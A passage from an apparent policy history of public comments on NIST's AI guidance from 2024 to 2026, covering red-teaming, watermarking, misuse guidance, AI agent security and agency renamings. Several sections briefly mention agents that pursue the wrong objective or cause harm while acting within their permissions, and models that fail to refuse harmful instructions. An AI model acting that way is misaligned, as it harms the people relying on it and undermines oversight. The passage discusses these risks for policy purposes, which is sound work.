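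Data & Society's *Response to RFI Related to NIST's Assignments Under the AI Executive Order* (2024) makes the more basic objection that AI safety methods "are contested and lack scientific validity", citing a letter to NIST from the House science committee. The research institute concluded that NIST had to build a consensus, and that the process should include civil society and "historically impacted communities". This is partly an argument about whose harms NIST would measure, since biosecurity experts would probably produce different tests from tenants whom a screening system had turned down.

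Few commenters addressed only one kind of harm. Schuett and colleagues concentrated on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control, but also wanted tests for bias and privacy problems. BSA considered a system high-risk if it makes consequential decisions about matters such as housing, jobs or credit, and wanted red teams to look for bias. The commenters disagreed mostly about emphasis, which matters when testing is expensive.

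Apollo and CSET both addressed what happens after an AI system is released. Apollo proposed that a government agency, perhaps NIST, collect reports of harm and near misses, as the Food and Drug Administration does for medicines, so that it could check whether the evaluations had missed anything. CSET devoted two of its six topics to errors and incidents.

### Voluntary guidance under a mandatory order

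The U.S. Chamber of Commerce repeated its 2021 objection to a one-size-fits-all approach. It said that businesses differ in size and resources, and that many already must follow laws on privacy, cybersecurity and intellectual property. Business Roundtable (2024), an association of more than 200 chief executives, also wanted guidelines that companies could tailor, and asked NIST to explain how the new work fit with its earlier publications.

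The Future of Life Institute thought the AI RMF had a loophole. A developer could identify a serious risk, document it, decide that the risk was acceptable to the company, and still be following the framework. The institute wanted NIST to set minimum "red-lines" that would stop a project, and to offer certificates to companies that passed an independent evaluation. "We cannot rely on AI companies to continue to self-regulate," it wrote. The Chamber's case for flexibility does not adequately address the loophole, because company size is a reason to vary the paperwork but has little to do with how much risk other people should have to bear.

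BSA's position was partly between theirs. It wanted both developers and deployers of high-risk systems to carry out impact assessments, and said developers should give deployers the information "reasonably necessary" for theirs, including known limitations. NIST had left this gap in AI RMF 1.0. The Chamber asked how far a deployer could rely on its vendor's red-teaming. The Future of Life Institute put the main responsibility on developers because they know most about their systems, but wanted a liability regime that could hold anyone in the chain liable.

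Twenty states objected to the order itself. Utah Attorney General Sean Reyes led their letter, which only Republicans signed, according to State AG Report's *Republican AGs Express Concern over Potential for Political Bias*. President Biden had used the Defense Production Act to make developers report on their models. The states argued that the act lets a president order the production of goods for military defence but not supervise a new technology, and that Congress should decide. In passages that Fox News published, they said the order would "further entrench large tech incumbents" and told NIST not to "push a partisan agenda of censorship" in the name of fighting disinformation.

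Most of this was outside NIST's control. NIST's guidelines were voluntary, and the reporting duty came from section 4.2 of the order, which was not part of the RFI. But section 4.2 required developers of dual-use foundation models to report the results of red-teaming based on NIST's guidance, so a company that ignored the guidelines in its own work could still encounter them in its mandatory reporting.

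### Labels and copyright

OpenAI described three ways to identify synthetic images, audio and video, and a weakness in each. A watermark is a hidden pattern that software can detect, but it may not survive cropping or resizing. A classifier is a model trained to recognise AI output, but it can mislabel a human artist's work as AI-generated. Signed metadata, such as that defined by the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) standard, records where a file came from, but anyone can remove it, and social media platforms often do so by default.

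BSA supported C2PA and urged the government to use it instead of inventing another standard. It claimed that, together with tools like watermarking, such standards provide "secure, indelible provenance". The metadata, at least, is not indelible. OpenAI, which was about to add C2PA metadata to its own images, told NIST that a user could remove it "fairly easily". Schuett and colleagues noted that a screenshot is often enough to remove it. They thought metadata was best for people who want to prove that a picture is genuine, such as journalists, and that watermarks should supplement it. They suspected that companies had been slow to adopt watermarks partly because they feared losing customers to competitors.

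The Future of Life Institute wanted labels to identify the developer and the system as well, so that people could trace harmful content to its source and hold the developer liable. It considered the added cost negligible. The Chamber answered NIST's questions in general terms, saying that developers could not solve the problem alone.

The RFI did not directly ask about training AI on copyrighted work. Three music associations commented anyway, as did Karla Ortiz, apparently the concept artist who was suing Stability AI over its use of artists' work. Stability AI also commented. The Future of Life Institute mentioned copyright in passing, noting that letting red teams see the training data might help enforce the law.

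### The Generative AI Profile

The commenters on NIST's list for the draft companion, the Generative AI Profile, differed somewhat from those who had answered the RFI. The new commenters included METR, which tests models for dangerous autonomous abilities, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risk of losing control of AI. The music associations commented again, but National Nurses United and Friends of the Earth did not. Tennessee's attorney general, who had signed the Utah letter, submitted a comment with 13 other states.

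Trade associations again submitted comments. SIIA (2024), which represents nearly 400 companies in the information business, commented on the Profile and the global standards plan. BSA (2024) asked for six changes to the Profile. One was support for the "full legal use" of data in training, including copyrighted and personal data. It also wanted NIST to revise its recommendations on independent audits, tailor its red-teaming recommendations to the circumstances, and take account of each organisation's role.

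NIST published the final version on July 26, 2024, the 270th day after the order. The agency cut the suggested actions from more than 400 to just over 200. This suited the business groups, but it may not have been a response to their comments, since almost any reader of the draft might have asked for a shorter list.

NIST moved the section on intellectual property closer to BSA's position. In the draft, NIST warned that generative AI systems may infringe copyright and that their training data often includes protected works. In the final version, it tied the risk to uses that are not fair use, the US doctrine that allows some copying without permission. NIST did not say whether training counts as fair use, leaving the main dispute between AI companies and artists to the courts.

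The final Profile recommends both internal and external evaluations. It also advises organisations to check that the people running exercises such as red-teaming are not directly involved in developing the same model. A company can satisfy that advice with employees from another team. The advice is therefore compatible with BSA's position but much weaker than what Apollo and the Future of Life Institute meant by independence.

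NIST adopted the idea of red lines, as some commenters had advocated, but did not specify numerical limits. It suggested that organisations set minimum thresholds for deciding whether to deploy a system, and plan how to halt one that poses an unacceptable risk. Because each organisation still chooses its own thresholds, the loophole that the Future of Life Institute had described in February remained.

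### After the revocation

President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025. Three days later, he called for a review of everything agencies had done under it, with instructions to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy. The revocation ended the order's reporting requirement, which had been the main target of the states' legal objections. It did not cancel the Profile, a voluntary document that NIST kept on its website.

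The Trump administration was also sympathetic to the states' complaint about disinformation. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, it told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the AI RMF.

The government continued to test models under agreements with developers. In 2024 the AI Safety Institute, the NIST unit set up after the order, arranged to receive major new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before and after release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The Trump administration renamed the unit CAISI, and the Action Plan gave it a role in evaluating AI. By May 2026 CAISI had signed new evaluation agreements. Insurance Journal (2026) cited press reports that the White House was considering an executive order creating a government review process for AI tools. The order that followed in June called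 for a voluntary framework giving the government access to leading models before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement, according to an October 2026 analysis in Lawfare.

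## Comments on misuse guidance and AI agents, 2024 to 2026

NIST released the first draft of its misuse guidance, NIST AI 800-1, in July 2024, the same month it finished the Generative AI Profile. The AI Safety Institute wrote the guidance mainly for companies that develop dual-use foundation models. It covers deliberate harm to public safety or national security, such as using a model to help make a biological weapon or launch a cyberattack, but not accidents.

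The second draft of the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) has seven voluntary objectives. Developers should identify how people might misuse a model, plan to manage the risk, protect the model from unauthorised access, measure the risk, reduce it before release, monitor and respond to misuse afterwards, and disclose how they do all this. The practices under each objective are only examples of how to meet it.

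In its comment on the first draft, IAPS asked NIST to reorder the objectives to follow a model's lifecycle, from an assessment before training to an analysis after an incident. The Center for Data Innovation, a technology think tank, asked NIST to add incident reporting. SIIA wanted looser guidance that would mark untested practices as aspirational and allow for some differences between models.

### The second draft

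The January 2025 draft partly addresses each commenter's concerns. It still has seven objectives, but NIST added a diagram showing where each one falls in the lifecycle. In a footnote, NIST acknowledged that some objectives may be hard to achieve fully "based on the state of the science", in which case the practices may mainly help a developer get closer. This is close to what SIIA meant by aspirational, though the footnote doesn't identify which practices are untested. NIST also wrote that members of the public can report misuse to the police, incident databases and companies. Apollo Research had gone further in February 2024, proposing that a government agency collect the reports.

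NIST applied the guidance only to marginal risk, meaning the new or additional risk that a model introduces. OpenAI and TechFreedom had both argued for comparing a model's risks with those that already exist. This comparison favours the developer whenever the dangerous information a model provides is already easy to find.

NIST adopted less of what the Future of Life Institute requested. The institute had asked NIST to extend the definition of a dual-use foundation model to dangerous models that are small and specialised. NIST kept the definition from Executive Order 14110 and left smaller models out, though it conceded in a footnote that people can misuse them too. The institute had also requested external red-teaming of every dual-use foundation model. NIST did far less, describing outside evaluators as a complement to the developer's own work.

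The draft gives roles to eight groups besides the original developer, including cloud providers, app stores, government agencies and users. A company that builds on somebody else's model can start from the developer's information when managing misuse. This is more specific than anything in AI RMF 1.0 about the same problem, but it depends on the developer sharing that information.

NIST acknowledged that anyone's ability to measure misuse risk was very limited. A cheap early test may suggest a dangerous ability that a more realistic test doesn't confirm, and the realistic test may be too dangerous or unethical to run. Expertise on chemical and biological weapons is scarce, and some of the information is closely guarded. OpenAI and Apollo had described similar difficulties the year before. Like Apollo, NIST offered guidance anyway.

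There is little sign that NIST ever finished the document. The second draft cites Executive Order 14110, which President Trump revoked that same month, but it also cites the National AI Initiative Act and a presidential memorandum on national security, so NIST did not need the order to continue. *Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Oh Lam, 2026), a digest for the Technology Policy Institute (TPI), includes NIST AI 800-1 among the documents that NIST was recommending to commenters in 2026, but its link leads to the July 2024 draft.

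The comments on the second draft are also harder to find than those from earlier rounds. NIST took them by email and said they were subject to release under the Freedom of Information Act, which does not commit it to posting them. Readers looking for any comments from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta can check the company's own website first, then file a request under the act if needed.

### From AISI to CAISI

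In 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, responded favourably. Its president, Brad Carson, saw the centre's focus on security vulnerabilities and model evaluation as a sign that the administration wanted security as well as innovation, and he urged lawmakers to ensure it had enough resources and authority.

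The centre's January 2026 RFI, on the security of AI agents, fitted the new emphasis. NIST asked what threats agents face, how to protect them, how to assess their security, how to limit and monitor them in use, and what research or policy would help. Comments were due on March 9, and NIST said they would inform voluntary guidelines.

Wallsten and Oh Lam counted more than 80 substantive comments. The docket is probably much larger, since Amazon's comment is numbered 532. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Hugging Face, Microsoft and OpenAI submitted comments, as did banks, defence contractors, security companies and many of the trade associations from earlier rounds.

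### Extending the existing guidance

Commenters most often asked NIST to build on its existing work. Amazon, Microsoft, ITI, CSET, Hitachi and the telecommunications association USTelecom wanted NIST to adapt the AI RMF and its cybersecurity publications to agents rather than create a separate framework. Wallsten and Oh Lam attribute this view to "almost everyone". NIST had partly invited that answer, because the RFI pointed commenters to its existing documents and asked whether those documents needed extensions for agents. The business groups of 2021 had likewise defended a flexible framework after NIST said it would write one.

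Trade associations including the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), BSA, TechNet and the Consumer Technology Association also repeated their call for voluntary guidance, as did the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank. ACT | The App Association added that NIST should not assume every company has the resources of the largest cloud providers, or it would shut out small developers.

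Wallsten and Oh Lam doubt that calling a NIST standard voluntary makes much difference. They expect courts to treat it as a measure of reasonable care, and government buyers and insurers to include it in their requirements. If they are right, trade associations have more to gain from influencing the content of the guidance than from keeping it voluntary, and groups asking for binding rules could get part of what they want without a new law.

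The Future of Life Institute (2026) saw a different problem with building on the existing guidance. It argued that agents that each comply with the rules can still cause harm through their interactions, so a framework that certifies components one at a time would approve an unsafe system. Monitoring each agent more closely wouldn't help, because no single agent causes the harm. NIST could address this by extending the AI RMF, but only if the extension covered whole systems.

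Commenters also agreed that developers can't rely on a model to refuse harmful instructions. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, argued for at least one fixed control outside the model, as did the AI search company Perplexity and the security companies CrowdStrike and Elastic. Security companies sell such controls, so their support is weaker evidence than support from the Forum, whose members build the models.

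### Identifying agents

If an agent can spend money or change records, other people's systems need to be able to check whose agent it is and what it may do. Many commenters wanted each agent to have its own verifiable identity and limited permissions that can be withdrawn quickly. They generally considered NIST's digital identity guidelines, SP 800-63, a good basis but incomplete.

Commenters disagreed about whose design to use for identifying AI agents. Okta, which sells identity software, wanted "first-class digital identities" for agents. GoDaddy, which sells domain names, proposed an agent naming service based on domain names. The OpenID Foundation, Cloudflare, Twilio and Ericsson also commented on identity.

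Several of these companies were promoting their own products or methods. Wallsten and Oh Lam thought the number of competing firms made it hard for any one of them to capture the whole process, but they worried about identity, because if NIST chose one company's design, every other company would have to build to it. This is a good reason for NIST to specify what an identity system must do and leave the design open, as it did with the AI RMF, but agents from different companies may then be unable to recognise one another.

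### How much human oversight

Commenters who discussed human oversight mostly wanted it to depend on how independently an agent acts and how much is at stake. Docusign, which makes software for signing contracts, gave the example of an agent that renews a million-dollar contract without anyone checking. ServiceNow, Intuit and Okta also wanted human approval for consequential actions.

The "risk triage" that the U.S. Chamber of Commerce suggested in 2021 rests on the same idea, and both leave open who decides what counts as consequential. Under voluntary guidance, the company using the agent would decide, even when someone else would bear the loss.

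Researchers at Princeton proposed looking at reliability. They argued that critical infrastructure needs systems that work between 99.9% and 99.999% of the time, and contrasted this with the agents of early 2026. That range runs from one failure in a thousand actions to one in a hundred thousand. At 99.9%, a person might be able to catch the failures of an agent that acts rarely, but not those of one that acts thousands of times a day.

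Oversight also depends on good records of what agents do. The Partnership on AI, CSET and the software company Splunk all said that standards for logging and monitoring agents were underdeveloped. Without such records, a human supervisor could approve individual actions but be unable to reconstruct what an agent had done.

### Whether safety belongs with security

Security usually means protecting a system from an attacker. In the RFI, NIST defined it more broadly to include models that nobody has tampered with but that cause security problems by pursuing the wrong objective. This brought back some of what the old AI Safety Institute would have called safety, but only where the result was a security failure.

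Anthropic and Microsoft both said that federal definitions of a security incident, including those in NIST's incident response guide, SP 800-61, do not fit cases where an agent has permission to act but still causes harm. An organisation could therefore suffer serious damage and conclude that it had no incident to report. The Future of Life Institute's concern about interacting agents also involves harm without an intruder.

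NIST has since taken up the problem. In May 2026 it held a workshop on AI incidents with more than 400 participants. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), which announced the resulting report that November, covers malfunctions and unintended actions as well as attacks, and lists an update of SP 800-61 as future work. The comments may have helped, but NIST attributes the project to the AI Action Plan, which the White House published eight months before the comments were due.

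### Two readings of the same comments

In May 2026, NIST published its own account of the agent comments, *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (NIST AI 800-5; Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026). According to its abstract, commenters widely agreed that agents create new security threats, and that existing cybersecurity principles still apply but need adapting. They wanted the government to give practical guidance, help organisations share information and promote standards.

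Wallsten and Oh Lam reached similar conclusions a few weeks later. Their list of proposals for shared resources is more detailed and includes tests designed for agents, which Google wanted, and a public database of AI vulnerabilities, which Lockheed Martin and the AI Policy Network wanted. Outside the docket, Mackoul (2026) went further than either summary in *Assessing Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence*, a blog post for the Computing Community Consortium that called agent security "fundamentally different" in many ways from earlier cybersecurity problems.

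NIST's abstract reports that security concerns are holding back the adoption of agents, a finding missing from TPI's ten main points. That finding suits an agency with a mandate to promote innovation, although companies that sell agents also have strong reasons to say it. TPI pays more attention to who asked for what and who might profit, while NIST's abstract names no commenters and does not mention competition.

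TPI's account also has gaps. It links to only about 70 submissions and does not include the Future of Life Institute's. Meta, IBM and NVIDIA are missing too, but since TPI left out at least one letter, this is weak evidence that they did not comment. TPI rarely says how many commenters held a view, and it names only six who held the position it attributes to almost everyone. Its links do make it easy to check claims against the original letters, which is worth doing because NIST's 2021 summary misattributed some comments.

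### Super intelligence and the drafts now open

In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or SI. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reported in December that some agencies still used the old term. NIST has mostly switched. Its old topic page on AI is now titled *Super intelligence* (2017), though the menu still links to the "AI Risk Management Framework".

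NIST now uses "SI" for the same systems it used to call AI, although the term usually refers to a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities. "SI" in a new draft therefore doesn't mean a more advanced kind of machine. Anyone searching NIST's site will need both terms.

CAISI became CAISSI. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre makes voluntary agreements with developers and tests models for "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The misuse guidance mainly covers these risks, so much of that work has continued even if the document has not. The centre also evaluates foreign models, including GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, and has the task of opposing "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad.

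NIST put at least six drafts out for comment in 2026. The four whose comment periods have closed are *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems*, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* and a set of templates that NIST calls a "zero draft", an early text meant to speed up the writing of a standard.

| Draft | Subject | Comments due |
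|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 800-2 | Automated tests of language models | March 31, 2026 |
| "Zero draft" | Public documentation of AI systems | September 16, 2026 |
| SP 800-239 | Security of AI data centres | September 25, 2026 |
| NIST AI 200-2 | Evaluating AI systems across different fields | October 6, 2026 |
| SP 2400-102 | Attacks on AI systems and defences against them | December 18, 2026 |
| SP 2400-801 | How far AI raises people's abilities | February 22, 2027 |

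Some commenters posted their comments on NIST AI 800-2 on their own websites. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) draws on the researchers' work on agent reliability. The National Fair Housing Alliance's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), from a coalition of civil rights groups, praises NIST for developing the framework and stresses that evaluation standards determine what developers measure. The coalition misnames CAISI as the "Center for AI Safety and Innovation", so a search for the correct name could miss the letter.

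The draft *Adversarial Machine Learning* (SP 2400-102; Hamin, 2026) is the newest edition of a NIST guide to the vocabulary of attacks on AI. The agent RFI had referred commenters to the previous edition, and NIST (2026) says the new one focuses on agents. Hamin wrote it with four others, including researchers from the UK AI Security Institute and the company ElevenLabs. Hamin also helped write NIST's summary of the agent comments, so at least one author knows those comments well.

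CAISSI announced the draft of SP 2400-801 in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Uplift is the extra ability people gain from using AI. OpenAI had tried to measure it for biological threats before the 2024 round. Judging by its number, SP 2400-801 may succeed NIST AI 800-1, the misuse guidance, as SP 2400-102 succeeds NIST AI 100-2. If so, NIST has replaced advice on managing misuse as a whole with advice on one part of it, measurement.

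NIST is taking comments on SP 2400-102 by email. Emailed comments do not automatically go into a docket on regulations.gov, so they may become public only if NIST or the commenters post them.
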